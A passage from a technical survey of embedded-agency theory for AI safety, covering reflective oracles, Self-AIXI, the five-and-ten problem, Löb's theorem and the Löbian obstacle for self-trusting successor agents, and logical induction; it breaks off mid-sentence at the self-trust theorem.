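Alice and Bob ruled each other out because a strategy that does well against everything in a class may lie outside the class. A few small classes avoid this. In one example from Leike and colleagues, two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply is always another policy in the class, whatever a player believes about the other's t. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may lie outside the class.

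Leike and colleagues build a much larger class, which contains every policy that a program can compute with access to a given reflective oracle. An agent in this class can compute a weighted mixture of all its hypotheses, because the oracle supplies the missing probabilities for programs that never finish. It can also compute its best action. Suppose two actions have expected values of 0.62 and 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.62 − 0.60 + 1)/2 = 0.51, then queries the oracle on whether this probability is more than 0.5. If the oracle returns yes, the agent takes the action worth 0.62. If the two values were exactly equal, an agent without an oracle might refine its estimates forever without detecting the tie. The oracle always returns an answer, and either answer is correct in a tie.

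Unlike AIXI, these agents can therefore consider worlds that contain other agents as powerful as themselves.

Wyeth and colleagues use this class to study Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game and give every policy in the class some prior probability. They show that these players eventually learn to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the other wins if the sides differ. Players who care mostly about the current round end up showing each side about half the time.

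Foster and Young argued in 2001 that such players would almost never learn this. A rational player randomizes only if both options have exactly the same expected value, and a tiny random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has enough influence on the players' beliefs to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection within the theory, but it depends on a precision that real payoffs don't have.

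A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know the rules. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which one player, Ann, repeats heads, heads, tails, while her opponent, Ben, always shows heads. Ben wins when the sides differ, so he wins a third of the rounds. He could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads. But if he starts out almost certain that he will never get another reward if he changes his policy, he has no reason to experiment. His policy is optimal according to his own beliefs, and he never collects the evidence that would correct them.

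Agents can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling. They pick one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act on it for a while, and then pick again. This makes them try actions that a Bayesian like Ben would avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that the probability that these agents play close to the best reply approaches 1 over time.

All of these players must consult the same oracle. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road might each ask the oracle whether the other will probably keep left, then keep left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. Under some valid oracles both drivers keep left, and under others both keep right. If the drivers consulted different oracles, they could collide. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to see how it would apply to real people.

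### An agent that forecasts its own moves

AIXI plans on the assumption that it will make the best move at every later step. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its later moves instead. It has a model ξ of its environment and a model ζ of its own policy. After a history h, it chooses

$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_{a} V_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h a)$$

Here V is the reward the agent expects if it takes action a now, its observations come from ξ, and its later actions all come from ζ. The agent therefore maximizes only over its next action. With two actions and 20 moves to plan, it compares two actions instead of about a million sequences of moves.

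Suppose the right button gives a reward of 6 and ends the game, and the left button leads to a choice between 10 and 0. AIXI values the left button at 10 because it assumes that it will then choose the 10. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 50% chance of choosing the 10, it values the left button at 5 and presses the right one. It would have chosen the 10 if it had pressed left, because it would have had no later moves to predict. Self-AIXI will press left only if it thinks it is more than 60% likely to choose the 10, but it can't observe itself making that choice if it always presses right.

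Wyeth and colleagues compare this agent to people, who make plans without knowing what strategy they will ultimately follow. They also find gaps in the argument that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI. Catt and colleagues had assumed that the self-model covers the policy the agent follows, but gave no class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues prove it for the class of policies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle. The self-model gives every policy in that class at least some minimum weight, and the policy that results from using the self-model is also in the class.

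An agent of this kind can mispredict its own actions only a limited number of times. If its true policy never randomizes and has weight 2<sup>−50</sup>, there can be at most 50 occasions on which the self-model gives the agent's actual choice a probability of one half or less. The reasoning is the same as for Solomonoff's mixture, applied to the agent's own actions.

This still doesn't prove that Self-AIXI ends up acting like AIXI. The argument also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition that, according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Off-policy situations are ones the agent's own policy avoids, like the choice between 10 and 0. Self-AIXI saves planning, but no physical machine could run it because it also needs the reflective oracle and a mixture of infinitely many policies.

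### Agents inside the universe they predict

Self-AIXI models itself and its environment separately, while Meulemans and colleagues combine the two models. Each hypothesis their agents consider is a "universe" that describes the agent, how it learns and its environment. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so either can be evidence about the other. If it finds that it tends to cooperate, it may conclude that similar agents do too.

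The prior makes such similarities more likely because it gives simpler universes more weight, and a universe with two copies of one program is simpler than a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length. Suppose the agent's program is 1,000 bits long, and it takes 20 bits to say that another agent runs the same program. The prior odds that the other agent is an exact copy are then about one in a million. If the agent treated the other's program as unrelated to its own, those odds would be about 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>. If an unrelated agent would make the same choices only half the time, 30 matching choices would raise the odds from one in a million to about a thousand to one in favor of a copy.

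This changes what the agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks the other player will match its choice with probability c, it expects 3c points from cooperating and 5 − 4c from defecting, so it should cooperate if c is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that thinks its choice gives no information about the other player's should always defect, because defecting gets it more points whatever the other player does.

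The embedded agent follows evidential decision theory, so it chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Critics who prefer causal decision theory object that the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the similarity between the agent and its copy is real and that ignoring it leads to worse predictions. Both sides can accept the calculation, but they disagree about whether 3c is the right value for cooperating when the agent can't influence c.

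Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, their behavior comes close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs. These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Suppose two agents decide independently, but each thinks the other will match its choice 90% of the time. If both always cooperate, every round seems to confirm the belief, and neither discovers that it could get 5 by defecting. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach an embedded equilibrium, in which their policies are best given how similar they actually are.

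Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles, with a prior that covers all computable universes, so that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent can then hold consistent beliefs about other agents that are predicting it. This solves the problem of the agent being part of its world, but only by using an oracle that could not exist in any computable world.

### The five-and-ten problem

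An agent that knows itself too well can reach absurd conclusions about what would happen if it acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that wants as much money as possible and has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the rules of its world, which give it the value of the bill it takes. It searches for a proof that "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

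No such proof should exist. But let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", and suppose the agent could prove it. Then:

1. The agent's search would find the proof, so it would take the $5.
2. The first half of P would be true, because taking the $5 pays $5.
3. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

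A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, the system can prove the statement. So P is provable, and an agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5. Its conclusion about the $10 bill is true only because the agent never takes that bill.

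The result depends partly on how the agent searches. If it starts with the shortest proofs and acts on the first comparison it finds, it takes the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the world is more complicated and the payoffs are the same, the honest proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length. More time to think doesn't help either, because the agent can use it to find the spurious proof.

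A little uncertainty about its own behavior may not solve the problem. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, which is worth 3. The right path is worth 5, but the agent has only ever taken it when a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and the damage reduces its payoff by 10. If the agent judges the right path by what usually happens when it goes right, it expects 5 − 10 = −5 and keeps going left, even though it would get 5 with its circuits intact. An agent like those of Meulemans and colleagues could make a similar mistake. It gives every action a nonzero probability, but its estimate for an action it almost never takes depends on the strange universes in which it does take it.

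Another remedy is for the agent to occasionally take each action at random and learn what happens. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will experiment. Otherwise it could treat the experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent do something different whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. The same contrarian behavior that made prediction impossible is useful here because it keeps the agent uncertain about its own actions.

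Random experiments can also give misleading results. Suppose a guard occasionally steals something at random. His employer may not foresee a single theft, or may see no point in punishing it, so the experiment makes stealing look worthwhile. But if his policy were to steal regularly, an employer who could judge his character would never have hired him. A person who knows she will take the $10 bill can still see that the other bill is worth only $5, even if she thinks she would take it only if she were blind. Demski and Garrabrant say nobody yet knows how to make a formal agent reason this way reliably.

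### Is there an introspection threshold?

Zhang and colleagues use quines and Kleene's theorem to argue that an agent must be able to represent itself completely before it can keep improving itself without outside help. They call this requirement the introspection threshold and compare it to von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They also review experiments on language models and conclude that the models show only "quasi-introspection", such as a partial sense of which questions they can answer.

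They present the threshold as a conjecture, but they support it with several theorems, and there are problems with the most important ones. Their self-improving program ω simulates its own text for T steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified text, f(ω). They apply Kleene's theorem to f and get

$$\varphi_{\omega} = \varphi_{f(\omega)}$$

Read literally, this equation means that the modified program computes exactly what the original did. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues measure performance only by what a program computes, so by their own standard this program has not improved. They needed a program that outputs f(ω), not one that behaves like f(ω). Kleene's theorem also provides this if we apply it to a procedure that turns each text x into a program that prints f(x). With this simple correction, the result is that a program can read and rewrite its own text.

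The theorem that such a program can turn itself into any other program by repeatedly modifying itself is harder to repair. The definition requires each modification to come from the rule the program already contains, but the proof replaces that rule with one that tries every possible text, and then with one that outputs the desired program. A program whose rule always leaves its text unchanged also satisfies the definition, and it can never become any other program.

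Another theorem is meant to show that complete self-modification requires a complete self-description. According to the proof, a program must output its entire text even to carry out an edit that changes nothing. This assumes that a program can only modify itself by writing out a whole new version. But a program that can overwrite any byte of its own million-byte file can change one byte without reading or reproducing the rest, and it doesn't need to do anything to leave the file unchanged. The theorem may hold for programs that must write out their successors in full, but it doesn't show that every self-modifying system needs a complete self-description.

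Zhang and colleagues are more convincing about what a complete self-description can't provide. They use Rice's theorem, a standard result, to show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it performs above a given level. An agent can test a proposed rewrite for a limited number of steps, but some rewrites behave well throughout the test and fail later.

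## Can an agent prove that its own reasoning is sound?

A test covers only the steps the agent has time to run, while a proof can cover every step a program will ever take. An agent might therefore act, and rewrite itself, only when it has a proof that doing so is safe. To defend this policy, it would need a reason to believe what it proves. Logicians call a proof system sound if everything it proves is true. The most direct defense would be a proof, in the agent's own system, that the system is sound.

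### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode strings of symbols, including proofs, so PA can express facts about its own proofs. Write □P for "PA proves P". To prove its own soundness, PA would have to prove "if □P, then P" for every statement P. Löb's theorem, which led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5, stands in the way. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves "if □P, then P" only when it proves P anyway:

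$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

For example, nobody knows whether PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it doesn't, PA can't even prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true".

The proof uses a self-referring sentence, built much like a quine. Suppose PA proves "if P is provable, then P", and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

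1. Suppose L is provable.
2. PA can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable.
3. PA can combine this with L itself to prove P.
4. So if L is provable, P is provable, and by the starting assumption P is then true.
5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P". This is equivalent to L, so PA has proved L.
6. PA can now verify that L is provable, and with step 5 this gives P.

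*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. When P is "0 = 1", the statement "if P is provable, then P" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. If PA proved this statement, it would also prove that 0 = 1. The same is true of any stronger system with a definite list of axioms.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent runs a dam and moves the gates only when it has a proof, in some system T, that the move is safe. It wants to hand the work over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Before it does so, it needs a proof in T that the successor's actions will be safe. The argument looks easy:

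1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. But the second line is a claim that T is sound, and by Löb's theorem T proves it for a given action only if T already proves that the action is safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI described this problem, which researchers call the Löbian obstacle. They were studying tiling agents, so called because the same design repeats from one successor to the next, like tiles across a floor.

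The agent could avoid the obstacle by working out and checking each of the successor's actions in advance, but then it would hardly need a successor. Someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess program could play those moves herself. MIRI's researchers therefore want an agent to approve a successor based on general facts about how the successor makes decisions, without knowing its specific actions. They call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict what smarter minds would do.

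*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the agent can't even rely on itself. A short argument might show that T proves opening the gates is safe, even though the proof itself is astronomically long. The agent then knows that the proof exists, but under its rule it can't act until it has written the proof out.

The designer could let the agent act on a proof that a proof exists, but Weaver found cases that this doesn't cover. Suppose the agent must show that the gates will hold on every future day. Even if it proves that, for each day n, T proves that they will hold on day n, it may be unable to conclude that they will hold every day.

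No consistent system of this kind can always take that last step, because it could then prove its own consistency. For every number g, T can prove that g doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1, since either a finite check confirms this or g does encode such a proof, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. T can carry out this argument for all numbers at once, so the last step would let it prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1.

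An embedded agent has time to search only for proofs up to some length, but it still faces the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the bounded version of the theorem that Andrew Critch published in 2019. Suppose the system can verify, for every large enough k, that a certain statement is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then, for every large enough k, the statement has a proof of length at most k.

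The bounded theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that the other will cooperate. Finding the proof would make both cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion true. The theorem implies that such a proof exists when k is large enough. It doesn't help the agent at the dam in the same way, because proving that an action is safe doesn't make it safe.

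### A countdown of weaker systems

An agent can prove that a weaker system is sound. Let T<sub>0</sub> be PA, and let each further system add the assumption that whatever the system below it proves is true:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \{\,\Box_{T_n} P \to P \ \text{ for every } P\,\}$$

An agent that uses T<sub>5</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>4</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>3</sub>, and so on. The fifth successor uses T<sub>0</sub>. It can still act on its own proofs, but it doesn't assume that any system is sound, so it can't approve another successor in this way. A chain that starts with T<sub>n</sub> therefore ends after n successors. If an agent starts with a million levels and each agent replaces itself after one second, the chain reaches T<sub>0</sub> in less than twelve days. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, because it has fewer axioms.

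Starting with a much stronger system only delays the end of the countdown. The system T<sub>ω</sub>, which combines all the finite levels, proves that each of them is sound. An agent using it can therefore approve a successor at level one trillion, or any other finite level, but it has to choose one, and the countdown continues from there. Lipman could extend his series of options past every finite level because he was counting upward. Any sequence that counts down through the transfinite numbers ends after finitely many steps.

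### Trust for an unspecified number of days

MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein found a way to stop the countdown, called parametric polymorphism. The proof system has an extra symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. If the system proves a statement about κ, it may assume that the same statement holds for κ − 1, provided that κ is above 0:

$$\kappa > 0 \to \big(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

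Suppose the agent at the dam acts only if it can prove that the dam will be safe for κ days, counting today. Tomorrow, a successor with the same system and rule will take over, and it will act only if it can prove that the dam will be safe for κ days from then. The agent can infer that the dam will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If it can also prove that the dam is safe today, that makes κ days, so it can approve the successor. The successor can approve the next agent in the same way, and no level is lost.

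An outside observer can see that the system is sound. If κ is 0, the extra axioms do nothing, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. The axioms are therefore correct for κ = 1, so everything the system proves is also true for κ = 1. The same reasoning extends to every later number. The observer can conclude that the dam will be safe for any chosen length of time.

The agent itself can conclude much less, since it can't prove that κ is above 0. The method also suits only certain goals. If the agent had to open the gates within κ days, it would have to open them today, because κ might be too small to allow a delay.

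Unrestricted trust would cause a different problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, and can infer that anything its successor proves is true. The successor will act only if it proves that someone will eventually press the button. The agent can therefore prove that the button will be pressed even if it does nothing today. Its successor can use the same argument tomorrow, and so on, so no one ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

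The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* proposes that, in a game a program can lose, program X should accept Y as its successor if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X therefore accepts an exact copy of itself, since the copy can't lose in fewer steps than X does. If X can't lose in one step, neither can Y. Since X hands over to Y, X then can't lose in two steps, so neither can Y, and so on. But this argument assumes that PA is sound, which a program that reasons in PA can't prove.

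Other results restrict the environment instead. Fallenstein and Soares had already proved that certain proof-based agents can tile if they can prove some simple properties of their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) shows that suitably structured causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, meet this condition.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's solution lets the agent act on statements that are "assertible", meaning they have a perfect rational justification. In his system, the agent may infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also can't assume, as ordinary logic would allow, that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

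The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows why these restrictions are necessary. If the sentence were true, it would be assertible, but by its own content it would also not be assertible, so it is false. An agent that could infer A from "A is assertible" could then conclude that the sentence isn't assertible, because it is false. But that is the sentence's content, so the agent would have proved the sentence both true and false.

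With these restrictions, Weaver's system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. One of its axioms is that all the main axioms are assertible. If A and "if A, then B" are both assertible, then B is too, so every later line of a proof is also assertible. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

This solves the problem of the gates. If the system proves for each day that they will hold, then for each day it is assertible that they will hold. Weaver's axioms then make it assertible that they will hold every day. He also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement and never proves that a false one is assertible. The designer can therefore let the agent act on statements it proves to be assertible.

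But this guarantee comes from outside the system, and it covers statements about arithmetic, not statements about dams. If asked why it should rely on assertible statements, the agent could reply only that relying on them is assertible.

### Probabilities and beliefs

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that an agent's probabilities can describe themselves almost exactly. If the agent gives a statement φ a probability strictly between a and b, it can be certain that it does so:

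$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

Let φ be the sentence "my probability for φ is below 0.5". If the agent gave φ a probability of 0.3, it would be certain that φ was true and would have to give it a probability of 1. If it gave φ a probability of 0.7, it would be certain that φ was false and would have to give it 0. The only consistent value is 0.5. The agent is then certain that its probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but doesn't know whether it is slightly below 0.5. Reflective oracles avoid paradox similarly, by giving random answers at the threshold.

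The agent has to accept this small uncertainty about its own beliefs. Demski and colleagues also note that the system isn't computationally feasible. Knowing its own beliefs accurately also doesn't make an agent's reasoning sound. An agent could be certain that the gates will hold, and certain that it is certain, and the gates could still fail. Logical induction goes further, because agents that use it learn how far to trust their later beliefs.

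Philosophers and economists often describe agents with logics of knowledge and belief instead of proof systems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that Löb's theorem causes contradictions in the most popular of these logics if the agent can consider self-referring sentences. Some of them assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this. By Löb's theorem, the agent would then know every statement, including false ones. A standard logic of belief makes the weaker assumption that the agent never believes a contradiction, but the theorem then implies that it does believe one.

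Löb's proof needs self-reference, the ability to combine beliefs by ordinary logic, belief in everything the logic proves, and positive introspection, which means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach considers self-reference essential for humanlike agents, and every logic of this type includes the second and third conditions, so positive introspection is the natural one to give up. He proposes two weaker logics that avoid the obstacle.

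People may sometimes believe things without believing that they believe them. But an agent that acts only on proofs can't easily give up positive introspection, because once it has proved something, it can check the proof and so prove that it has proved it. The Löb-safe logics may therefore describe people better than they help the agent at the dam.

### Recent work on tiling

Demski and colleagues study agents that maximize expected utility instead of requiring proof. In their terms, an agent trusts its future self if it wouldn't choose to change how that self will act. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for researchers to join this project, uses tiling to test designs. A design is flawed if an agent built that way would choose to turn itself into a different kind of agent, and most existing decision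 theories fail this test.

For example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid him after heads. Agreeing in advance to pay is worth $45 on average. But once the coin lands heads, an agent that considers only its current situation sees no reason to pay. It would want to rewrite itself before the flip, so its design doesn't tile. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, instead recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

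One version of UDT chooses the agent's whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it tiles if the environment responds only to what the agent does and not to how it decides. In that case, for any policy that involves self-modification, there is an equally good policy that produces the same behavior without it. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision. This version of UDT is also impractical, because a policy for a long history has far too many entries to choose at once.

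Another version chooses one action at a time. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, pressing red has an expected value of $5q and pressing green has an expected value of $10(1 − q). It will press red whenever q is above 2/3, though it would do better to press green both times.

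Demski and colleagues prove that this version also tiles under stronger assumptions. Suppose the agent could either rewire itself today to take the coast road tomorrow, which is worth 6, or leave the choice open. If it expects to choose the best road tomorrow, rewiring gains nothing, because the best road is worth at least 6. The agent can conclude this without knowing which road it will take, so this is a case of Vingean reflection.

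But the agent has to be confident in the value of its future choice. If it thought it would choose badly tomorrow and get only 5 on average, it would prefer to rewire itself. The proof excludes this case by assuming the agent never underestimates what its future choice will achieve. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the requirement that the agent be unable to predict itself. They also assume that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

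An online follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken the assumption about future choices. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. It also argues that, under further conditions, these errors average out to zero as the agent learns.

Even if this is right, an average error of zero allows occasional large errors. An agent that made a thousand errors of size 1 over a million rounds would have an average error of only 0.001. Any one of those errors could lead it to make a permanent change. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't fully learn from permanent changes to itself, because it never finishes observing the consequences.

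Limited computing power also creates a problem for UDT. An agent that has had little time to think starts with almost arbitrary beliefs, so what it would have committed to at the start may be foolish. Demski and colleagues compare thinking to gathering evidence. Suppose the agent sees some practice flips of the predictor's coin, which may be biased. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those flips, the agent should use them, and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips it saw and pay. Ideally the agent would use the results of its thinking in the first case and ignore them in the second, but it isn't clear what counts as an observation when the agent is only thinking.

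Demski is now asking when one logical inductor should trust another, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring program MATS. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other progress by AI.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* questioned how much the Löbian obstacle matters and preferred to accept a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes while the rest of the system becomes very powerful. This might make good behavior easier to prove, and the agent would never have to approve a replacement for the fixed part. But that part would remain in the agent's boundary, so someone else would have to justify it.

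### What a proof would leave open

Even if an agent could prove that its own system was sound, the proof would be weak evidence. An agent with an inconsistent system could also find such a proof, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own soundness. A proof in a stronger system is more informative, but only to someone who already trusts the stronger system, which would itself need support.

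A proof about the dam also depends on the axioms used to describe the dam. If those axioms overstate the strength of the concrete, the agent can validly prove that the gates will hold even though they will break. The definition of "safe" may also be wrong. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that when an agent relies on a proxy that differs from its real objective, its true performance can fall without any change in its goals.

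Sound reasoning can also be too slow. Suppose the agent needs ten minutes to prove that opening the gates is safe, but the flood arrives in five. Its reasoning may be sound, but the dam will fail before the agent finds the proof. Trying to prove first that a ten-minute search is worthwhile would also take time. The Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial, includes running time in its calculations, but it can't recover the time it has already spent looking for the proof.

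## Learning which of one's own reasoning to trust: logical induction and bounded inductive rationality

An agent that can't prove its own reasoning sound could instead learn which parts to trust from their track records. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea for beliefs about mathematics. A "logical inductor" gives every mathematical sentence a probability and revises these probabilities as it computes.

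Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who hasn't done the calculation should give it a probability of about 10%. Savage raised this puzzle with his bet on a digit of π.

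### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. Each day the agent sets the prices and must buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem that has a proof in Peano arithmetic of at most n characters.

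Traders try to profit from mistakes in the prices. One trader might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. It spends $2.47 net. Once the first two sentences are settled, its four shares are worth $4, and it owes at most $1 on Goldbach's conjecture, so it gains at least 53 cents.

Each trader is in effect a heuristic for finding errors in the agent's beliefs. The theory considers only efficiently computable traders, which produce their orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. To define success, let T<sub>i</sub> be a trader's trades on day i and D<sub>n</sub> the theorems published by day n. Let W be any assignment of true or false to all sentences that fits D<sub>n</sub>. The trader's possible net worth, over all days and all such assignments, is the set

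$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ fits } D_n \Big\}$$

A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a bounded loss. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

For example, suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5. Every share it buys from then on earns it 50 cents. The trader therefore exploits the market, so the agent is not a logical inductor.

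The criterion forces the agent to learn patterns before it can prove them. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. The agent could confirm each case by running the program, but the nth case might take far longer than n days. If the price of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" kept falling to 90 cents on day n, a trader could buy a share, wait for the program to finish, collect $1 and start again, gaining 10 cents each time without end. The price must therefore approach $1 long before the agent can confirm each case. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan, whose unproved claims kept turning out to be true.

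An inductor can also learn to trust the axioms it reasons from. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, but an inductor based on PA becomes almost certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction up to any length the inductor can calculate, even if that length grows enormously each day. It never becomes certain that PA is consistent in general. The inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories early if they can be listed efficiently. A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until it was refuted would trust PA just as well, but would be slow to give up a bad theory.

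### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three parts. Budgeter gives a trader a fixed sum and shrinks its orders so that it can't lose more than that sum in any case the published theorems leave open. TradingFirm combines the budgeted traders into one large trader, which exploits the market if any efficiently computable trader does. MarketMaker uses the orders this large trader would place at every possible set of prices to find prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing.

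Suitable prices exist because each trader's order must change continuously with the price. An order can't jump from buying to selling at 50 cents, for example, but must pass through zero. Suppose one trader values a sentence at 60 cents and buys 2(0.6 − p) shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. Another values it at 90 cents and buys 2(0.9 − p) shares. At 75 cents the first sells 0.3 shares and the second buys 0.3, so their combined order is zero and together they can gain nothing. If the sentence turns out to be true, the first trader loses money and can bet less in future. Prices therefore come to depend more on heuristics that have done well.

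When there are many sentences to price, MarketMaker relies on a fixed-point theorem. The theorem guarantees that some set of prices leaves the large trader doing nothing, buying at $1 or selling at $0 on each sentence. MarketMaker approximates these prices closely enough that the large trader gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n. Its total gain therefore never exceeds $1, so neither the large trader nor any of the traders that make it up exploits the market.

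MarketMaker finds these prices by trying one list after another. If the large trader deals in 20 sentences and the search tries prices in steps of 1/1,024, there are about 10<sup>60</sup> possible lists, and MarketMaker must check each one against about a million ways the 20 sentences could be true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Using traders that need less computation, such as those that need at most n<sup>2</sup> steps, would give a faster but less capable inductor.

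However, an inductor always has to be slower than the traders it is meant to withstand. Otherwise, a trader could calculate the price of the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" and know whether it was true. The trader would then not have to rely on the smooth response to prices that the rules require. It would buy if the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents either way. It could exploit the market by waiting for each bet to settle and repeating this with a new sentence. This is a case of nostalgebraist's complaint that a rule which searches a set of strategies usually lies outside the set.

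### Trusting later beliefs

Since PA can describe computations, an inductor also has beliefs about its own prices. Given a long series of self-referring sentences like "today's price of this sentence is below 80 cents", it sets prices closer and closer to 80 cents, much as the self-describing probabilities of 2013 settle near their threshold, until no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents the next price will fall on.

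The self-trust theorem concerns what the agent thinks today about its beliefs on a later day f(n). Let φ<sub>n</sub> be a series of sentences that the agent can write down efficiently, and let p<sub>n</sub> be a series of probabilities. Then

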